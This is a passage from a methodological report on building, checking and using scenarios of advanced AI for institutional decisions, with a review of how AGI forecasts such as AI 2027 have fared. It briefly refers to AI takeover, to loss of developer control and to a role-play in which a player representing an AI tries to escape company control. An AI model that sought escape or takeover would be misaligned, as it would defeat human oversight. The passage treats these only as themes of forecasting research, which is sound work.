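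The player who represents the AI system can imitate a machine's patience, secrecy or indifference, but cannot think of a plan that only a superintelligence would find. No exercise design can remove this limit. If that player fails to escape the company's control, the group has learned only that the safeguards were enough to stop a person working for an afternoon.

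## Checking scenarios before anyone relies on them

An institution has to make its decision before it can see whether a scenario about 2040 came true. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) points out that events cannot falsify such scenarios in the short term. A group can still check beforehand whether each story could happen, whether its parts fit together and whether it helps with the decision. A scenario can pass all these checks and never come true, but if it fails one, the group should repair or drop it before a board spends money because of it.

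### Six criteria and how to test them

Five of the usual criteria for checking scenarios come from the scenario planner Ian Wilson: plausibility, internal consistency, relevance, challenge and differentiation. Researchers who study scenario methods often add traceability.

Checking **plausibility** means checking only whether the story could happen. The program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built tests this event by event, and a group can do the same on paper by numbering the events and writing an actor, a motive and a cause beside each. An event fails if it has no motive. In the program's version of Shell's exercise, the embargo would have failed if the analyst had not written down that the oil producers wanted one. When the actor is a superintelligence, the motive is a guess, and the group should mark it as a guess.

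**Internal consistency** means that no part of a scenario contradicts another. Abdelwahed and colleagues write rules that must hold at every stage, such as "an embargo requires united producers". A scenario breaks this rule if the producers impose an embargo and then split up while it is still in force. The accountants could write similar rules and check each scenario against them year by year. For example, if legislators abolish the requirement for a human signature in 2031, no accountant can lose a licence in 2033 for failing to sign.

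A scenario has **relevance** if it bears on the decision. The program's rule is that something the organisation cares about must have changed by the end, but this misses temporary damage. If firms stopped hiring trainees for four years and then resumed, the scenario would fail this rule even though four years of students had been unable to find work. A better test is to ask a member of the syllabus committee what they would do differently after reading the scenario.

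**Challenge** means the scenario contradicts what the organisation expects. The group should write that expectation down before drafting anything, because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected something else. The expected future may differ from the present. If most of the accountants already believe that AI will take over auditing, *Stall* challenges them more than *Takeoff* does.

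**Differentiation** applies to the whole set of scenarios, which should differ in structure rather than be variations on one story. The simplest test is to list each scenario's driver values side by side and merge any two scenarios whose differences would not affect the decision. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* describes a mechanical engineering company that measured consistency and differentiation numerically and used the results to revise its scenarios over eight workshops with its managing directors.

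**Traceability** means that a reader can follow each claim back to a source or a stated assumption. The reader should also be able to learn why the authors combined particular values in one scenario and why they chose that set of scenarios. Someone who took no part in the exercise can test this by picking five sentences at random and looking for the basis of each. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does fairly well here. Its rule about open-weight models contradicts its explanation, but outsiders can see this only because CFG published both.

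*Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* uses another list, scoring scenarios on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. None of these criteria tests whether a scenario challenges the client's beliefs, so one that only repeated them could get full marks.

### A consistency check on four drivers

Suppose the accountants want to check four drivers, each with two values. AGI, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work, arrives in 2028 or 2036. Takeoff lasts either less than a year or at least five years. Superintelligence either exists by the end of 2040 or does not. The law in 2040 either requires a human to sign company accounts or does not. These values make 16 combinations and 24 pairs of values from different drivers. For each pair, the group asks whether both values could be true in the same future.

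| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2036 | Takeoff under 1 year | Takeoff 5 years or more | Superintelligence by 2040 | No superintelligence by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff under 1 year | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Takeoff 5 years or more | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Superintelligence by 2040 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| No superintelligence by 2040 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | | |
| Signature required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
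| Signature not required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one pair is impossible. If AGI arrives by 2036 and takeoff lasts less than a year, superintelligence must exist by 2037. Removing that pair leaves 12 of the 16 combinations.

Two of the 12 combinations are still impossible, although every pair in them passes. Both have AGI in 2036, a takeoff of at least five years and superintelligence by 2040, but that takeoff would end in 2041 at the earliest. The group therefore has to read through the combinations that survive the pair check, and ruling out these two leaves ten.

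The accountants should treat the "unlikely" pair differently and keep it. Legislators might well drop the human signature once superintelligence exists, but they might also keep it because they distrust the machines. Striking out the pair would rule out three more combinations because of a forecast. The pair is also worth keeping because a world where the law still demands accountants whose work nobody needs would be awkward for their professional body.

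The exercise also shows that the third driver, whether superintelligence exists by 2040, is nearly redundant. The date of AGI and the length of takeoff determine the answer in every case except a slow takeoff that starts in 2028. The group could replace the third driver with a more informative one, and give the first driver a third value for the case where AGI never arrives.

Cross-impact balance analysis replaces "yes" and "no" with scores for how strongly one value promotes or hinders another. Suppose the accountants decide that superintelligence by 2040 counts −2 towards keeping the signature and +2 towards dropping it, and that AGI in 2028 counts −1 and +1. If both happen, keeping the signature scores −3 and dropping it scores +3, so the method rejects any scenario that includes both and keeps the signature. The method accounts for the combined effect of several drivers, which checking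 pairs separately cannot do. But it also turns the group's forecasts into consistency rules, and a small change in the scores can change which scenarios pass.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI-simulated experts to supply the scores, which usually come from a workshop. It then varies the scores at random from run to run to see which scenarios hold up. Varying the scores this way is worthwhile with human experts too. A simulated panel costs little to run, but if one language model plays all the experts, they may all make the same mistake.

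### Agreement between raters

A scenario's quality score means little if it depends on who gives it. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) addresses this problem for scenarios used in crisis management. Its criteria come from the research literature and include creativity, because a careful scenario can still fail to imagine anything new. Before applying the method to a larger set of scenarios, the researchers tested it with scholars and practitioners to determine inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different people's ratings of the same scenario agree. They describe the method as empirically verified.

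Anyone who repeats such a test should allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 16 of 20 scenarios and agree on 16 of the 20 verdicts, or 80%. If each had passed 80% of scenarios at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which most researchers would call only fair agreement.

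Raters should agree more often about whether a scenario is consistent than about whether it is relevant or challenging. If they disagree about whether a story contradicts itself, they can look for the contradiction together, and one of them will usually turn out to be wrong. Relevance and challenge depend on the institution. A scenario in which firms stop hiring trainees matters more to the accountants' body than to a hospital charity, so raters from the two should score its relevance differently.

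### Putting scenarios to practitioners

Frattini and colleagues' interviews show how much such judgements depend on the audience. They wrote two scenarios about software engineering. In one, companies record their whole development process in documents and instructions that AI agents can carry out, and engineers maintain this "engine" while it builds the software. In the other, the engine is part of the product and keeps rebuilding it as users' needs change.

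They selected four managers based on availability. The managers had 12 to 20 years' experience and came from financial technology, medical technology, the car industry and telecommunications. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the first author presented the scenarios in words and pictures. The managers then commented on the scenarios and rated them from 1 to 5 on Wilson's five criteria and on desirability. The researchers added desirability because managers may push harder for a future they want.

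Three managers rated plausibility 5. The car-industry manager rated it 2, arguing that engineers know things they cannot put into words, so no set of documents could hold all their skill. This was probably the study's most useful result, because it identified the assumption both scenarios depend on. The researchers now plan to build a prototype to test that assumption.

Novelty ratings varied for another reason, which was that a scenario meant to be extreme was close to current practice for part of its audience. The telecommunications manager gave the first scenario a 2 and the second a 5, and the financial-technology manager said that building new products the way the first scenario described was already a convention. The medical-technology manager, by contrast, gave novelty a 5. Usefulness ratings ranged from 2 to 5, and the car-industry manager thought the path towards the future was more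 relevant than its end point.

The four managers' ratings of 4 or 5 for consistency and differentiation are weak evidence. People hearing a scenario for the first time can say whether it sounds coherent, but they have no time to compare its parts. The same researcher presented the scenarios and collected the ratings, which may have made the managers kinder, and three of the four held AI-specific jobs. Frattini and colleagues acknowledge both problems and consider the managers' reasons, especially their objections, more informative than the scores. They also added qualifications to the first scenario after the interviews, so the published version differs slightly from the one the managers rated.

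An institution can afford a study of this size. It could improve the study by having someone other than an author run the interviews and by including people whose jobs are at risk. The accountants, for example, should talk to trainees as well as partners.

### Expert review at the Centre for Future Generations

CFG used a larger group to review its scenarios of advanced AI. It invited people from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep commercial interests out. CFG says the group had 20 experts, though its appendix names 18 people, including three of its own senior fellows. The reviewers received a first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured sessions that November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. CFG staff asked them about plausibility, gaps and the treatment of the main actors. They also asked specialists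 about specific topics, such as asking biosecurity experts about weapons developed with AI.

CFG's staff had assumed that an arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. After feedback during the review that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, CFG added *Multipolar world* as an alternative to *Hot war*. Reviewers saw the need for this second ending because they had different views of how governments behave. A consistency check would not have revealed it, because a scenario in which a race leads to war is internally consistent.

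Later changes received less scrutiny. CFG changed an ending of *Take-off* after the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, but did not hold another structured round of outside review.

Excluding industry staff also left out the people most likely to know what unreleased systems can do. And it did not make the reviewers independent of other AI scenarios. Two of them were working on a scenario of their own, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published as *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month CFG finalized its text. Other reviewers included Tom Davidson, who had built an influential model of takeoff, and Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, which founded a study group that CFG's staff attended.

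The projects shared material as well as people. CFG drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story early on when choosing which drivers to track, and it usually used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as the upper limit for its own yearly figures. Similar forecasts of growth in computing power from the two projects therefore count as one estimate rather than two.

The overlap extends to RAND. Jeff Alstott of RAND reviewed CFG's scenarios, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback on their report on AGI forecasting. In it, they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". They also find few independent models of AGI's arrival and little independent checking of the influential ones.

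If *n* experts each estimate a quantity and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally reliable: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about four. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among CFG's reviewers.

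The correlation is not perfect. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. They also think the case for earlier AGI is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. Agreement across these methods is better evidence than agreement among scenario writers who read each other's drafts, though the people who use these methods also read one another's work.

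Shared assumptions do less harm when reviewers are correcting facts. One specialist in Chinese AI policy can fix an error that 19 other reviewers missed, even if all 20 agree about takeoff. The problem arises when a reader treats the reviewers' approval as confirmation of an assumption the reviewers already held. An institution should therefore ask reviewers to state their views on the main assumptions before reading the draft and, for each assumption, recruit at least one reviewer who rejects it. The people RAND thanks hold more varied views, since they include both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly.

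### Signs of a failed check

Removing the adjectives makes it easy to see when scenarios differ only in tone. If the same companies release the same systems in the same years, and one version calls the result "empowering" and the other "dehumanising", the group has written the same scenario twice. This is especially likely when a group writes only two scenarios. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, recommend writing more than two, partly to avoid a choice between an "all good" and an "all bad" future.

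Uneven treatment usually reveals which scenario the authors favour. It may be the longest and most detailed, and the one in which governments act wisely and technical problems are solved on time, while the alternatives depend on someone acting foolishly. One test is to show the scenarios to colleagues without saying who wrote them and ask which future the authors want. If nearly everyone picks the same one, the authors should either rewrite the others with equal care or openly present their favourite as a normative scenario.

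Another warning sign is a review that changes only the wording. Either the reviewers agreed with the authors from the start, or the authors did not want to hear objections. It is just as worrying when the people who must act on the scenarios were not involved in developing them. Crawford and Wright had two independent raters classify 213 scenarios from the first months of the pandemic. People outside the organisations or communities concerned had written 77% of them, and only 25 involved decision-makers from the affected sector. The true shares may be less extreme, because consultants publish their scenarios to attract business and other organisations often keep theirs private.

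Scenarios also go out of date. Only five of the 43 organisations in the study revisited their scenarios during that first wave, although the facts were changing every week. One of the five, the consultancy PwC, published a new report in June 2020 with fresh data on the pandemic but repeated its two May scenarios word for word.

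## What the evidence says about accuracy and usefulness

An accurate scenario may not help anyone. In 1972, Shell's planners foresaw an oil disruption, but most of the company was slow to prepare for it. Accuracy and usefulness therefore need separate evidence. Several forecasters have compared stories about AI with later events. Researchers know less about whether scenarios improve people's judgement, because they have run only a few experiments.

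### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Predictions of when AGI will arrive have a poor record. In a 2015 study that Sarma and colleagues cite, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The finding gives no reason to trust an expert's date more than an amateur's, though a prediction that resembles failed ones can still come true. Many of the older predictions are hard to score because they were informal and vague about what would be achieved.

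Forecasters today define the event more carefully, give probabilities and keep records, but those records cover short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain score on a test by the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on such questions may not carry over to AGI. There are also no data on whether AI researchers, who know the technology, predict the date of AGI more accurately than superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

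On the short-term questions, most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although fully validating the result could take several years.

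Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within two months a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative.

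Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none has appeared. The accountants' body should therefore not assume that if AI does better on tests than forecast, it will also affect jobs sooner than forecast.

### A story from 2021

Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that *What 2026 looks like* could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". He had just helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. He suggests that OpenAI noticed the story, since the company hired Kokotajlo, who wrote it, a year after it appeared. The story was less accurate about AI propaganda, one of its main themes, which has been less effective than many people feared.

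One successful story is weak evidence that its author can forecast well, because people write many stories and remember the ones that fit. If 50 people each wrote a story with a 5% chance of matching events this well, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A second attempt by the same author is a better test, since readers know whose forecast to watch before the results come in.

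### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, contains many numbers that outsiders can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the actual pace of events with the pace it had predicted. If a test score was supposed to rise by ten points in six months and took twelve, the pace would be 50%. The team put the overall pace at about 65%.

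That figure depends on how the team combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team summarised each category first and then combined the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The table shows some of the predictions, including later ones.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
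| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

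The grading also exposed an incorrect curve in a graph the team had published. The graph showed the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a person would need. Actual progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a correct curve from the same model.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may be because it stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been a clear miss.

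The worst errors by then were social and political. In the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting computing power. The team concedes that it would probably have heard if this had happened. Its largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no sign of an increase.

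Other people's assessments are broadly favourable but are weaker evidence than they seem. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that progress that autumn was about one month behind the scenario, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, based partly on the team's own figure of 70% to 90%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

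### Dates that moved both ways

The team's forecast dates have moved by years, first later and then earlier. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved later. The table combines figures from Sarma and colleagues, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland and colleagues. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

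| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | |
| Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | |
| About January 2026 | A company would give up all its programmers before its AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A company would give up all its researchers before its AI | 50% chance before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

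The November change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from that assessment that AI alone has made research progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the speed-up had been one of the scenario's weakest measures.

Sarma and colleagues, writing before the November change, call such revisions healthy because they show forecasters responding to evidence. The revisions are also a reason to put little weight on any single date. In August the forecasting team was somewhat encouraged that three methods of predicting when AI would automate coding gave similar dates. The methods were based on the length of tasks AI could complete, the speed-up it gave programmers, and company revenue. Within three months the team had data that were very unlikely under its model.

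Lifland's forecasts also show the risk of changing plans with every update. The original model predicted that AI would outperform the best programmers in December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and said 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to replace researchers in 2027, although the team's scheme places that milestone after outperforming programmers. An institution that followed each update would have reversed its plan twice in two years.

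### What outside critics dispute

Some critics argue that the forecasters have been tracking the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected task lengths with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Benchmark trends suggest that the best model of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The original *AI 2027* projections were also more than 100 times too high by this measure.

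Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not released comparable data and may be ahead of the other two companies. Some of the requests in real work may also be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look less reliable than it is. Even so, the comparison contrasts sharply with Todd's results, in which most forecasters expected AI to reach three-hour benchmark tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The same systems can be ahead of a forecast on tidy tasks and far behind it on messy ones, so a scenario should specify which kind of task it covers.

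In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Companies whose researchers become more productive have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual level, overall progress could be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, a company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues rather than lose the newest models, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total help, because the alternative was going back to GPT-5.2, not working without AI.

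These objections have not persuaded everyone. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, known for arguing that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress soon and sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. It also reports that many people are sceptical.

### Why early successes say little about superintelligence

The early chapters of *AI 2027* mostly extend trends that were already measurable, such as revenue, computing power and test scores. About two years into the story, an intelligence explosion begins, and the plot then depends on the goals of AI systems, how governments react and whether anyone can keep control. Predicting the early trends well is weak evidence of skill at predicting these later developments. The poor results on China and public opinion are a particular concern because the later chapters rely heavily on politics.

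A scenario's early successes should raise a reader's confidence in the view behind it only to the extent that they were less likely under rival views. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the view that AI research will accelerate itself all the way to superintelligence, and 80% to the view that bottlenecks will stop it. Suppose the early successes had a 70% chance under the first view and 50% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the 20% should rise to 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 26%. If the successes had only a 10% chance under the second view, the 20% should rise to about 64%.

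Rising revenue is weak evidence, since people who consider AI a normal technology can also expect it to sell well. METR's assessment is stronger evidence, because some sceptics did not expect AI to speed up research so soon. But Tadepalli points out that it concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence later accept that this automation could come early. They think going from there to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything requires data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect.

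The grading method has a similar limit because it assumes that the team's path continues to superintelligence. A pace of 65% or 90% measures how far events have moved along that path. At 65% of the original speed, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation cannot predict a plateau in 2028, because earlier progress would look on schedule.

### What reviews of scenario planning found

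Scenario planners rarely claim to predict the future, so their method should be judged mainly by its effect on decisions. Evidence of that effect is thin. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies by RAND and RAND Europe researchers for the European Environment Agency, found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed. The few studies of effectiveness were generally positive, but only one measured organisations' performance. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital, though this may be because successful firms are more likely to use scenarios.

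The review's least encouraging findings concern surprises, which are a common reason for using scenarios. An American commission examined 20 national security studies and found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. In a separate comparison of 22 scenario studies, no exercise built on a formal model included a surprise. The review also cites an argument that the two-axis method tends to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent.

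Managers may also reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. Many stories about superintelligence end in human extinction, which leaves a board little to plan for.

### Experiments on confidence and framing

Most people are too confident in their judgements about the future, so a method that reduced their confidence would usually help. Two early experiments produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people less certain.

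In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a firm's market share, and to give a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which indicates less confidence. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends over five decades, including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

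Unlike the second experiment, Schoemaker's had no control group, so his MBA students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer. The two groups of students also differed in how well they knew their subjects. A committee that reads stories about superintelligence has to judge unfamiliar events decades ahead, so it resembles the undergraduates more than the MBA students and may finish the exercise more certain than it should be.

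A third experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), found that scenario planning reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. For example, people may approve a plan when told it saves 80% of jobs but reject it when told it loses 20%. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just spent time on a method may overrate the decision it led to.

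### Three workshops with working experts

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were considering investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners. The first two workshops used this procedure:

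1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read their scenario, discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it.
3. The experts answered the original questions again.
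4. All the groups then watched videos of every scenario and compared their votes, after which the experts answered the questions a third time.

Overall confidence barely changed. In the first workshop, 55% of the 343 judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, but the spread of confidence levels stayed about the same. In the second, 70% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. Some experts became more certain and others less, and the changes largely cancelled out.

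In the second workshop, the direction in which experts changed their judgements depended on the one scenario they had worked with. When the group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% for all investments. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% for all investments. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgements, compared with an average of 71%.

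In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible option, committing money to specific projects, 65% of the time. After seeing several scenarios, they chose it 50% of the time and chose the second most flexible option 23% of the time, up from 12%.

These are the most realistic experiments available, but none had a control group, so some answers might have changed just because people were asked the same questions twice. The analysis treated the 351 pairs of answers from the third workshop's 27 experts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experts also were not accountable for their recommendations. Most importantly, the study measured whether judgements changed, not whether they improved. A flexible plan can be wise, but it can also cost more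 and delay something that everyone needs.

Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, ran experiments on how easily the starting material influences people who work with scenarios. Crawford gave volunteers descriptions of organisations, including a zoo and a confectionery company, in high-threat and low-threat versions, and tested how they came up with ideas, linked causes to effects and evaluated the results. Even very small changes in the information could bias several of these kinds of thinking. This is a problem for any exercise that begins with a briefing on AI, because whoever writes the briefing has to decide how alarming to make it.

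### How the choice of scenarios can steer a decision

The workshops and Crawford's experiments suggest that whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes the delivery company UPS's 2001 purchase of Mail Boxes Etc., which had more than 3,500 shops in the United States. UPS's managers had considered four scenarios, but decided to invest in shops because of one of them, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World". They might not have invested if a different scenario had taken its place.

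The choice of scenarios could sway the accountants' body just as easily. A committee that studies only *Stall* will probably want to keep the present qualification, and one that studies only *Takeoff* may want to close it. The effect could be stronger than in the transport workshops, because few accountants have firm views about superintelligence and the least certain experts were among the easiest to sway. People who already favour a policy should not be the only ones choosing the scenarios.

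An institution can also measure how much its scenarios influence people. Suppose the 20 members of the syllabus committee first rate the options privately. Ten members chosen at random then work through the scenarios, while the other ten spend the same time discussing the decision without scenarios. Everyone then rates the options again. A larger change in the first group would suggest that the scenarios had an effect, though with 20 people chance could easily produce a modest difference. If the members also write down their reasons, the committee can see whether they learned something new or just remembered the most vivid story.

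### Forecasts that change what they describe

Published forecasts can influence events as well as private decisions, an effect called reflexivity. Moore's law is a well-known example. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry then used the trend as a baseline for its technology plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's explanation that the trend became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not follow it would fall behind.

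A forecast of superintelligence could work in the same way. It can attract money and talent, and a company that believes its rivals will build superintelligence by 2028 has a reason to hurry. A story in which the United States barely leads China may persuade officials in both countries to race. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) makes the political argument that such stories serve the companies that tell them. A company seeking investment does benefit if people think its product may soon transform the world.

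The charge is a good reason to check who wrote and funded a scenario, but it does not show that the scenario is false. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, whatever their motives. The charge also fits some authors better than others. Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's findings by calling for the industry to pause, which would cost the leading companies a great deal. A warning may still encourage a race that its authors oppose, but it is hard to tell how much, because profit and competition already drive the companies.

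Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims to be accurate and is not a recommendation. They also hope it will start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. Because the story ends in human extinction, this second aim amounts to hoping that people will act on the forecast and prevent what it predicts, as they might when a public health warning helps them avoid an epidemic.

This defence makes the forecast harder to score, because forecasters could credit their own warning for any disaster that doesn't happen. The AI Futures Project has partly addressed this by assuming, in its forecasts since August 2026, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Such a forecast is untested if governments impose a pause, but wrong if progress levels off when nobody has slowed down. Anyone who publishes a warning should state such conditions in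 advance, including which visible actions would count as heeding it.

Smaller institutions face the same problem within their own fields. If the accountants' body published a scenario in which firms stop hiring trainees by 2031, students might choose other careers. Firms would then have fewer applicants and turn to AI sooner. The body could reduce this risk by publishing the scenario together with its plans to help students who enrol now.

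## Turning scenarios into decisions and triggers

Once a group has written and checked its scenarios, it returns to the decision it started from. It lists its options, scores each one in every scenario, and looks for a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well in all of them. Scoring every option in every scenario guards against the bias found in the transport workshops, where experts favoured whatever suited the one scenario they had studied. Some steps are too expensive or too hard to reverse to take now, so the group sets triggers for them. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that makes the institution revise its plan or act.

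### Listing the options

An option belongs on the list only if the institution could carry it out with its own money, staff and legal powers, so a school would not list "Governments should slow AI down." Carrying on as before also counts as an option, because that is what will happen if the board cannot agree.

For each option, the group should write down the cost, who can approve it, how long it takes and how hard it would be to undo. Reversibility matters more than usual here, because a board that has already sold its buildings, for example, will have fewer choices when later decisions arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in rapid succession.

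Take a charity that runs ten schools and a pension fund for its staff. It has three options:

- **Carry on** with the same courses, staffing and investments.
- **Build reserves and retrain.** The charity saves enough to pay salaries for nine months, trains its teachers to work with AI, and spreads the pension fund's investments more widely.
- **Rebuild around AI now.** AI tutors take over most of the teaching, and the pension fund moves heavily into AI companies.

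It also has four scenarios. In the *plateau*, AI stops improving much. In *gradual change*, AI keeps improving and spreads over 15 years. In the *fast controlled takeoff*, superintelligence arrives within a year or two of human-level AI and its developers stay in control. In *severe disruption*, developers lose control, or cyberattacks and mass unemployment overwhelm ordinary services for years.

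### Scores and regrets

The scores below are invented to show the method. They run from 0, where the charity collapses, to 10, where it teaches well and pays every pension in full.

| Option | Plateau | Gradual change | Fast controlled takeoff | Severe disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Build reserves and retrain | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Rebuild around AI now | 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

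An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score in that scenario. In a fast controlled takeoff, for example, rebuilding scores 8 and carrying on scores 2, so carrying on has a regret of 6.

| Option | Plateau | Gradual change | Fast controlled takeoff | Severe disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
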